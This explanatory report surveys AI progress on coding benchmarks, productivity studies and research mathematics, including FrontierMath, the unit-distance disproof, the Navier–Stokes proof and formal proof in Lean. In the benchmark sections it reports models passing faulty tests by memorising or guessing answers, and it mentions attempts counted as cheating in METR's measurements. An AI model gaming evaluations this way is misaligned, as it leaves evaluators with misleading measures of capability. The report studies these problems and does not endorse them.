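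SWE-bench contains small repairs, and RE-Bench contains problems that take a person about a day. Scientific software can take years to write, and often nobody knows in advance what its output should be. The benchmarks therefore test only the easier part of the forecast. Faster research also requires scientists to do something useful with the extra code.

### A small repair and a day's work

According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each SWE-bench task is a problem that developers have already fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. For example, Django, a framework for building websites, once accepted usernames that ended in a line break. An AI system that attempts this task receives the complaint and Django's code from before the fix. It has to find the rule that checks usernames and write a patch, a set of changes to the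 code. The patch only needs to change the end of a search pattern in the two places it appears.

A program then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the AI system has not seen. The first set failed on the old code, and the second passed. The repaired code must pass every test in both sets, so the system gets no credit if it fixes usernames but breaks something else.

RE-Bench is closer to research. Epoch AI compares its seven problems to the take-home tests that companies give job applicants, and each takes a person about eight hours. The agent starts with a working program and has to improve it, with no correct patch to match. It tries a change, measures the effect and decides whether to build on it or try something else. Its score depends on how much it improves the program. However, somebody else has chosen the goal and written the scoring rule.

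By the end of 2025, the record had risen from 0.61 to 1.13, past the human experts' score of 1. If that rise took a year and scores follow Epoch AI's S-shaped curve, the record would reach 95% of the maximum in early 2027 for a maximum of 1.5, or in early 2028 for a maximum of 1.82. By this rough check, the 2027 forecast still looks reasonable.

Epoch AI had less evidence about scientific software. In 2025, scores were rising steadily on SciCode, where AI systems solve scientific programming problems from a written description, but had only begun to rise on PaperBench, where they must reproduce a research paper's results in new code. Progress was steadier on CORE-Bench, which also provides the original code. PaperBench is probably hard largely because AI systems must work out what the researchers did but left out of the paper. A scientist who describes a program in ordinary language will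 leave things out too, so PaperBench is a better guide to the 2030 forecast than SWE-bench.

### How SWE-bench wore out

When Epoch AI made its forecast, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 70%. In the six months before February 2026, the record rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark, investigated whether this was due to the models or to faults in the problems. It selected the 138 of the 500 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

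The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required a detail the task didn't mention. For example, one task is to make a diagram tool recognise Python's type hints, but the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix fails if its function has another name. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked features the task didn't describe. In one case, the developers of a mathematics library had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests checked all three fixes although the task described only one of the bugs.

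The benchmark has 82 faulty problems, about 16% of the total. An AI system that solved every problem except these would score about 84%, so 80.9% was already close to the most that skill alone could achieve. Epoch AI could not tell whether the 13% of problems that none of its models had solved were hard or faulty, but the audit suggests that many were faulty.

Models could also score by remembering the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. They make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the record rose over those six months. In one, the tests required an option that the task did not mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the option from Django's release notes. OpenAI then probed models from three companies, and all could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the username fix given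 only the task's identifier.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

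Some broken tasks are too easy because incomplete repairs can pass the tests. Human reviewers considered 34.1% of the benchmark broken, and gave this as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark. The remaining broken tasks make up about a quarter of the benchmark, and in most of them a good repair could fail. Yet the best models were failing only a fifth of the benchmark, so they were probably passing some of the faulty tasks by guessing what the tests required or remembering the answer, although OpenAI had found less memorisation on this benchmark than on SWE-bench Verified.

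The forecast that AI would solve SWE-bench in 2026 therefore came true only loosely. Scores reached the practical ceiling, but they no longer measured programming skill well. The odds of success rose 13-fold in eight months on SWE-bench Pro but only 1.4-fold in six months on SWE-bench Verified, mostly because Verified scores were already close to the ceiling.

Benchmark makers can avoid some of these faults by testing a finished program as a user would. SWE-Lancer does this with real freelance jobs, priced at hundreds to thousands of dollars. Its tests give no hints about how to write the code, so Epoch AI thinks they allow more open-ended tasks.

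### From minutes to hours

METR's time horizons measure progress in human working time, so they can show how far AI systems have moved beyond small repairs. METR (2026) published new estimates in January, after expanding its set of tasks from 170 to 228:

| AI model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes–1.8 hours |
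| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |

The horizon has doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These rates amount to between 3.6-fold and 17-fold growth a year. The slowest is close to the 3.3-fold growth that Epoch AI cited in its forecast.

The choice of tasks affects these rates. When METR changed its tasks and the software that runs them, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half. The rise and the fall both make recent progress look faster. In March 2026, METR also corrected a calculation error that had affected its measurements.

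METR says that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It needs tasks that an agent often fails in order to find the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and it has few that the latest models cannot do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR estimated the human time for 26 of those instead of measuring it. The values also depend on how METR treats cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got a horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded those attempts and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considers none of these figures robust.

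A researcher who wants to hand over work needs a success rate higher than 50%. If success falls with task length as in METR's logistic curve with *β* = 1, an AI system with a 50% horizon of 5.3 hours would complete 80% of 80-minute tasks and 98% of 6.5-minute tasks. If the curve keeps this shape and the horizon doubles every 131 days, AI systems would reach a 98% success rate on five-hour tasks two years after reaching 50%. With a doubling time of 89 days, the gap would be about 1.4 years.

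METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects 99% horizons to grow similarly to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have similar trends.

### Do programmers finish sooner?

Agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it. To find out whether AI helps with ordinary programming, researchers have to watch programmers at work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers from large, mature projects this way in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years.

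Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on each task. The developers completed 246 tasks, which averaged two hours each, and reported the time they spent, including time on changes that reviewers requested. Because they defined each task before the coin flip, splitting the work into smaller pieces or producing longer code could not make AI look more productive. Most developers used Cursor, an AI code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

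The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%. It increased the time by 19%, yet after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%, respectively. The trial was small and tested models that are now old, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warn against assuming that AI would slow down other programmers or that later models would give the same result. The error in the developers' estimates is harder to dismiss, because much of the evidence that AI speeds up science consists of scientists' estimates of the time it saves them.

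METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first one:

| Group | Time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both newer results are compatible with no effect. But METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but two hours with it. If AI shortened half of a developer's tasks by 90% and had no effect on the rest, and the developer submitted only the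 rest, the trial would find no benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Some participants ran several agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

### Twice as many pull requests

Researchers can use a company's records to study a longer period without asking anyone to give up AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged.

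The company came close to doubling its output in the tenth month. The announcement itself changed little. A typical developer produced about 12% more pull requests after starting to use AI, and the gain grew with experience. These estimates compare each developer's change in output after adoption with that of colleagues whose use of AI did not change at the time. If an adopter's monthly output rose by 40% while those colleagues' rose by 20%, for example, the estimated gain from AI would be about 17% (1.4 / 1.2). With strict allowance for changes that affected everyone in a given month, the estimated gain was about 1.5-fold. The gain reached twofold only after roughly nine months of use.

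Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase. The pull requests became larger and included more new features and bug fixes, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. But developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, and the company paid for unlimited use, which few laboratories could afford. He and colleagues therefore treat the result as an upper bound on what a typical company would gain.

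Reviewers struggled to keep up with about twice as many pull requests each. Within months, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The company did not have to undo or repair merged changes more often than before. This is reassuring about the quality of the code, although mistakes that nobody noticed would not have been counted.

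The gain was concentrated in projects started since 2022 and barely present in older ones. This could help explain why the developers in METR's first trial did so badly, since they were all working on large projects they already knew well. Scientists may therefore gain more when they write a script to analyse one dataset, which is usually new and short, like the code that benefited most. They may gain less when they work on programs that simulate the climate or the behaviour of molecules, which can be decades old.

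### From more code to more research

Anthropic has reported a much larger increase. Its engineers merged, on average, eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the period from 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tries to work out what such an increase is worth in an analysis that he presents as his own opinion. Kwa (2026) starts from a standard economic formula in which research output depends on the amount of code, *C*, and the amount of everything else, *E*:

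*Y* = *C*^*β* × *E*^(1 − *β*)

Here *β* is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. Kwa estimates this share at about half. If code increases eightfold and nothing else changes, research output per researcher rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This exceeds the twofold limit on the speedup of a project that is half coding and whose steps are fixed. Kwa assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. For example, researchers might run ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run.

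How far code can replace other work depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Kwa finds that, once one knows code has increased eightfold, σ has little effect on the answer:

| σ | Increase in code per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83-fold |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91-fold |

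If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding far more productive for them to write eight times as much code, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up gives the same eightfold increase. Kwa also uses the increase as evidence that results don't each require a set amount of code and a set amount of other work. If they did, researchers would have had no reason to write more than twice as much code.

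That argument works only if the additional code is useful. People write more code when writing it becomes easier, and Kwa gives examples from METR, such as colleagues who redid a project's entire statistical method for one check. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for their tasks when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold. After also allowing for AI's greater help with less important code, Kwa estimates a gain of 1.8-fold to 2.1-fold. His central estimate, which doesn't correct for length, is 2.5-fold. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

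AI research depends on computing power for experiments as well as on researchers' output, so raising that output speeds up research by a smaller factor. Kwa cites a rough estimate in which overall progress grows with researchers' output raised to the power 0.55. By that estimate, a 2.5-fold increase in output makes research about 1.7 times as fast, which is compatible with Anthropic's position that its research is probably not yet going twice as fast.

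The gains are likely to be smaller in sciences that involve less coding. If a biologist who spends 30% of a project on code could do that coding eight times as fast, output would rise 1.9-fold by Kwa's formula, but a project whose steps are fixed would speed up only 1.4-fold. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because a biologist can't write more code instead of waiting for a culture to grow. Kwa's assumption suits AI research better, because experiments there are themselves programs.

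### When no test says what is right

Epoch AI notes that research results are often harder to check than a web page. A programmer who builds a website can usually see whether it works, but a program that analyses an experiment may run smoothly and produce a plausible number that is wrong, for example because it counts some patients twice. The scientist wrote the program to find that number, so there is no known answer to check it against. Epoch AI also notes that experts disagree about how much longer AI will take to transform programming for machine-learning experiments than other programming.

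Scientists have partial substitutes for a test suite. They can invent a dataset that contains a known effect and see whether the program finds it, or run a simulation on a simple case they can solve by hand. They can also have two people, or two AI systems, write the same analysis separately and compare the results, though both may make the same mistake. AI can help write all these checks, but someone has to know enough about the science to think of the right ones.

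The history of SWE-bench Verified suggests how difficult it is to write reliable tests. At least 82 of its 500 problems had serious faults, even though they were small repairs that developers had already completed, and three experts had independently checked each problem before OpenAI included it. Scientists who write tests for a new method have even less information to work from.

Checking code could therefore limit how much scientists gain even if AI systems can write complex scientific software by 2030. Epoch AI similarly suggests that engineers who oversee teams of agents may still have to study the code in detail from time to time, in which case agents would remain closer to advanced coding assistants than to independent colleagues. Cost is less likely to be an obstacle, since agents' successful attempts at difficult benchmark problems have cost much less than a person's time.

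Large scientific programs should be easier to check when they are translations of older ones. Researchers who translate an old simulation into a faster programming language can run both versions on the same inputs and look for differences. An agent can do this thousands of times without needing a person to supply the right answers. The new version would reproduce any errors in the old one, but researchers would at least know that the translation had not added more. A program for a new method has no older version to compare it with, and its first users may have to find its errors by comparing its predictions with experiments.

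## Mathematics: can AI settle open questions on its own?

Mathematicians have an advantage over scientists who analyse experiments with code, because a complete proof settles whether a result is true. If AI can do research in any field without human help, mathematics is a likely place for it to start.

In 2025, Epoch AI expected AI systems to solve the FrontierMath benchmark as early as 2027 if trends continued. Mathematicians would then have research assistants that could sketch arguments, find relevant results and formalize proofs so that a computer can check them line by line. Epoch AI also thought it plausible that AI would prove substantial results on its own before 2030, but could not say when.

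AI reached both milestones early. One system disproved a famous conjecture in May 2026, and by September another had solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems. Mathematicians are still working out how much of AI's output since then is correct and how much they can use.

### From exam questions to open problems

AI systems have moved up through several kinds of mathematical test, which become harder to mark as they get closer to research:

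| Kind of question | Example | How to mark an answer |
|---|---|---|
| School exam with a numeric answer | AIME, a qualifying exam for the US olympiad | A program compares two numbers |
| Olympiad proof | International Mathematical Olympiad | Markers read the argument and compare it with a known solution |
| Research-level question with a known answer | FrontierMath, First Proof | A program compares numbers, but only specialists can judge a full proof |
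| Open problem | Erdős problems | Specialists or a proof-checking program examine the proof, with no known solution to compare |

High-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. By 2025, AI systems had largely solved exams like AIME. Proofs are harder because a correct conclusion earns little if the argument has a gap. AlphaProof, a specialised system, did well on olympiad problems first, after practising on formal proofs that a computer could check. OpenAI then reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with a general-purpose model. Its developers describe the work in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*.

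Olympiad problems have short solutions that a talented teenager can find in a few hours. First Proof, a challenge from February 2026, instead used ten questions from mathematicians' unpublished research. OpenAI tried all ten with an internal model. It solved five, according to the headline of Harvey (2026), *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. But OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review, and few people may be expert enough in any one subject to do it.

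Nobody knows whether the statement in an open problem is true or whether today's methods can settle it. Solving one may matter less than it seems, since some problems stay open mainly because few people have tried them.

### FrontierMath and its errors

FrontierMath consists of several hundred short-answer problems, which Epoch AI keeps unpublished. Its Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to problems for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 contains research-level mathematics.

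*Sample Problems in FrontierMath* includes one of the few problems Epoch AI has released. It concerns the remainders left after dividing powers of a number by a prime. Dividing 2, 4 and 8 by 7 leaves 2, 4 and 1, so the powers of 2 take three steps to reach a remainder of 1, while the powers of 3 take six. Roughly, the task is to find the share of primes for which the powers of 2 take longer than the powers of 3. The answer is that share, multiplied by a million and rounded down.

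A program could test a few thousand primes and estimate the share to within about a percentage point. Getting all six digits this way would take about 200 billion primes, so simple brute force is impractical. But a solver could guess a formula, check that it agrees with the rough estimate, and submit the right number without proving anything, even though the proof would be most of the work for a research mathematician.

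The best score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, and 48% in May 2026. In June, Epoch AI published a corrected version of the benchmark after finding errors in 42% of all its problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 in September, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

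The corrections probably explain part of this jump. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to score on, the highest possible score would have been 58%, and May's 48% would have been 83% of that maximum. The odds of success would then have risen about eightfold between May and September, instead of the 44-fold that the raw scores imply. Not every error makes a problem unsolvable, so the true increase is probably between these two figures. Even an eightfold rise in four months is fast, and AI reached the September score before the earliest date in Epoch AI's forecast.

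### Testing AI on problems nobody has solved

Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath's four tiers. Epoch AI developed a separate collection, *Open Problems*, independently. Each problem in it is to find something that nobody has found yet but that a program can verify. One is to find a curve with a rare combination of properties. Finding such a curve may be extremely hard, but a program can test any proposed curve.

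The first of these problems that AI solved was a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who could not settle it then or in several later attempts. Brian had still classed it as only "moderately interesting", according to an Epoch AI announcement quoted by Human Progress. Mathematicians have to judge a result's significance themselves because no program can measure it. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester who helped choose the problems, says in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that tastes differ widely, so every mathematician will wonder why some of the problems were included.

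Bloom also maintains a website of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. AI systems solved some of these early, and people began to use them as an informal benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). To make the test more rigorous, Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He picked those that looked most difficult and interesting, and only included problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

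*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on proving or disproving mathematical statements in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs. Each system had one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of model use and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access but could search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. Epoch AI reported five solutions across all attempts, including some with larger budgets.

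GPT-6 Astra solved almost every research-level question with a known answer and almost none of the open ones. Part of the gap may arise because the open questions required a formal proof rather than a number. But mathematicians also choose questions with known answers partly because someone has managed to answer them, whereas Bloom's problems are those that nobody had yet managed to solve.

### How often can points be one unit apart?

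Erdős also made the conjecture that AI disproved in May 2026. In 1946 he asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed on a plane. A row of points spaced one unit apart has *n* − 1 such pairs. A square grid with the same spacing has almost 2*n*, because most points have four neighbours and each pair includes two points.

A finer grid does better. If the gaps are 1/5, a point is one unit from the points five steps away along its row or column. It is also one unit from the points three steps across and four steps up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Most points now have 12 partners. Other gaps work even better, because some numbers are the sum of two squares in many ways:

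| Gap in the grid | Partners of a point far from the edge | Pairs one unit apart among 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 19,800 |
| 1/5 | 12 | 56,248 |
| 1/√65 | 16 | 72,144 |
| 1/√1105 | 32 | 98,176 |

As the grid gets larger, the best number of partners keeps growing, but very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. More precisely, for any positive *ε*, however small, the count should stay below *n*^(1 + *ε*) once *n* is large enough.

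An unreleased OpenAI model disproved this. For some fixed *δ* above 0, there are arbitrarily large arrangements of *n* points with at least *n*^(1 + *δ*) pairs. This makes little difference in small examples. With a hypothetical *δ* of 0.01, *n*^*δ* would be only 1.15 for a million points, but it would eventually overtake the slow growth that grids allow.

The model supplied the arrangements and the argument that they work. According to Improve the News' *OpenAI Reportedly Cracks 80-Year-Old Math Conjecture* (2026), the proof uses algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the ordinary whole numbers, in a way that geometry specialists had not explored for decades. Grids were a hint in this direction, since their success depends on sums of two squares.

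People had supplied the question and the number theory. OpenAI's staff chose to test the model on open problems, and several outside mathematicians examined the result before the announcement. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Jacob Tsimerman had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture. Tim Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, called the solution a milestone. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said it was the first result by an autonomous AI that excited him in itself, not just as a sign of what might come later.

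Epoch AI had thought this kind of result plausible before 2030, and it came about eight months after the forecast. The task also suited a model that can run long searches, because one family of arrangements is enough to disprove the conjecture, whereas a proof would have had to cover every possible arrangement.

In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten more problems. OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each, but Willison (2026) pointed out that it did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used recent ideas from other mathematicians without properly citing them. Missing citations make it harder to judge how much of a correct proof is new.

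### Navier–Stokes: ten thousand agents and some human steering

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. If they did, they would stop describing the fluid at that point, because no real fluid can do this. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for a solution.

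On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a fluid's motion can break down. In the proof, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force sets it moving. A vortex then spirals inward, becoming longer, thinner and faster, while its total energy stays finite. The official statement of the problem allows such a force, but the proof does not settle whether the motion could break down without one. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

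OpenAI's agents did the mathematics, but its staff made important decisions. The staff launched the effort on 1 September after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They told some groups of agents to look for a proof that fluids always stay smooth, and others to look for a counterexample. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. They also used another AI tool to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on. The successful group had around 10,000 agents working at once. It finished 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a formal version.

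The rumours may have helped too, since people who hear that a problem has been solved know that it can be. They turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had solved a related problem in fluid dynamics. Both alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI denies this and says the two proofs differ significantly. It says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this unlikely.

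Mathematicians believe the proof is correct but have so far learned little from its 166 pages, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own work, thinks the proof could advance the field after "some serious re-writing". Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist, says everyone had expected this Millennium problem to be the next one solved. AI therefore took a few days to finish something that people were already close to finishing.

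### What has happened to the 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company says the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its more powerful paid service. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This would be much closer to independent research than the Navier–Stokes project was, but outsiders cannot repeat it until OpenAI releases the model.

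OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. That is about one family of results for every 11 problems. This is only a rough success rate, because a family can contain several results and some results are partial solutions. Two of the most notable results did not follow the usual procedure. One concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, and the other proves a special case of the Hodge conjecture. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, since a list of successes alone does not show which kinds of mathematics it still cannot do.

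Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error that invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to an outdated citation, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but the share with errors is still unknown because hardly anyone could have read most of the manuscripts by then. OpenAI says it found these problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

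Infobae reported in late November that about 42% of the main results have formal proofs. If each family has one main result, a computer has checked roughly 156 of them, and about 216 still depend on human readers. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the formally checked manuscripts first.

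Independent evidence indicates that some of the release is correct and important. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 Erdős problems by 29 October, and that OpenAI's release accounted for many of these solutions. Bloom had chosen the problems before OpenAI published its solutions, so the company could not have picked them to suit its model. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. The October solutions did not follow the benchmark's rules, so they do not raise any model's score, and GPT-6 Astra's 3% is not directly comparable with them.

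The manuscripts are harder to assess as contributions to mathematics. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his area, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better.

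These reactions come from small samples, but they fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that reading limits progress more than writing does. Although 722 manuscripts are few next to the 476,000 papers in Epoch AI's offline library, they arrived together, dealt with hard problems and had no human author who could explain a confusing step. Melissa Lee of Monash University says a colleague could not understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

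### What is left for mathematicians

In 2024, most of this had seemed further away. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, said that, without a real expert in the subject, the only near-term way to solve FrontierMath's hardest problems would be to combine a semi-expert, such as a graduate student, with AI and other software. Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, guessed that AI would overtake humans at research in about ten years. Mathematicians consulted about the benchmark expected an AI system that could solve such problems to handle calculations and routine technical work, while people directed the research and supplied the main insights.

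GPT-6 Astra has since solved almost all of a harder set of problems without a graduate student's help, and the unit-distance proof contained an insight that experts had missed. These results don't settle Borcherds' guess, because research also involves choosing the questions, developing theories that connect them and explaining the results to other mathematicians.

AI may already be choosing some of the questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that certain questions in the October release were very specific or went against what experts believed, and that they doubted anybody at OpenAI had thought of them. They suspect that the model came up with them itself, and OpenAI did not answer when the magazine asked about this. But producing a new question is easier than knowing which questions matter, and judging by Buzzard's seven out of 30, many of those in the release would probably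 interest few people in the field.

Theory is a stronger case for human work, at least for now. Buckmaster says deeper insight into Navier–Stokes would probably give mathematicians new tools for understanding complicated fluid motion, which could lead to better models of turbulence. A correct proof does not automatically provide those tools, because somebody has to find the idea that made it work and show how to use it elsewhere. James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, says it has been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the Navier–Stokes proof. The first manuscripts were badly written, but AI systems may improve at explaining too, and OpenAI has promised clearer papers and workshops on its major results. It would therefore be risky to assume that exposition will stay a human task until 2030.

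Mathematicians also disagree about whether to welcome the change. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the October release began a new era for mathematics. The Association for Human Mathematics called it a demonstration of power rather than scholarship and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. In September, 25 Fields medallists complained that AI companies and mathematicians have "misaligned goals". OpenAI has since set up an independent advisory group, which has recommended that companies disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind their results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The group will not advise OpenAI on how fast to pursue new results.

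By then, Tao was concerned about how mathematicians would treat one another. In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, he warns that even a rumour about someone's project can now trigger a massive AI effort to solve the problem before the original project reaches its full potential. Mathematicians, who until now have usually discussed unfinished work openly, would then have a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves. A graduate student who spends three years on one problem would have the most to lose.

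## Formal proof: can computers take over the checking?

Mathematicians can take months to check one hard proof, and OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts in a single day. A computer can check a proof, but only if someone first rewrites it in a formal language. This used to take so much work that few mathematicians did it. In 2025, Epoch AI considered automated formalisation to be at an early stage and expected AI to help mathematicians formalise proof sketches by 2030. About a year later, AI agents had formalised the proofs of two of the best-known theorems in mathematics.

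### How Lean checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking formal proofs. In Lean, a user writes definitions, a statement and a proof as code. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects the proof by checking whether each step follows from the rules of logic and from earlier definitions and theorems. The kernel is a couple of thousand lines of code, according to a Lean user in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), and people can replace it with other checkers to see whether they all agree.

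This is a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℕ)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m)
    (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  use m + n
  omega
```

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℕ)` | Names the theorem and introduces two whole numbers, *a* and *b* |
| `(ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m)` | Assumes that *a* is even, so *a* = 2*m* for some *m*, and labels this assumption `ha` |
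| `(hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :` | Assumes the same about *b*, with the label `hb` |
| `∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by` | States the conclusion, that *a* + *b* is twice some whole number *k*, and starts the proof |
| `obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha` | Picks such an *m* and labels the equation *a* = 2*m* as `hm` |
| `obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb` | Does the same for *b* |
| `use m + n` | Proposes *m* + *n* as the value of *k* |
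| `omega` | Runs a procedure for routine arithmetic, which shows that 2*m* + 2*n* = 2(*m* + *n*) |

Nobody has to trust the `omega` procedure, because the kernel checks the elementary steps it produces and rejects any that are wrong. The kernel checks a proof by an AI system or a careless student in the same way.

Authors can leave a gap in a proof by writing `sorry`, and Lean will provisionally accept the proof. A reader can find such gaps by having Lean list everything the theorem assumes. A finished proof should depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Authors can also build on Mathlib, a large community library of definitions and theorems that Lean has already checked.

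### Practice without a human marker

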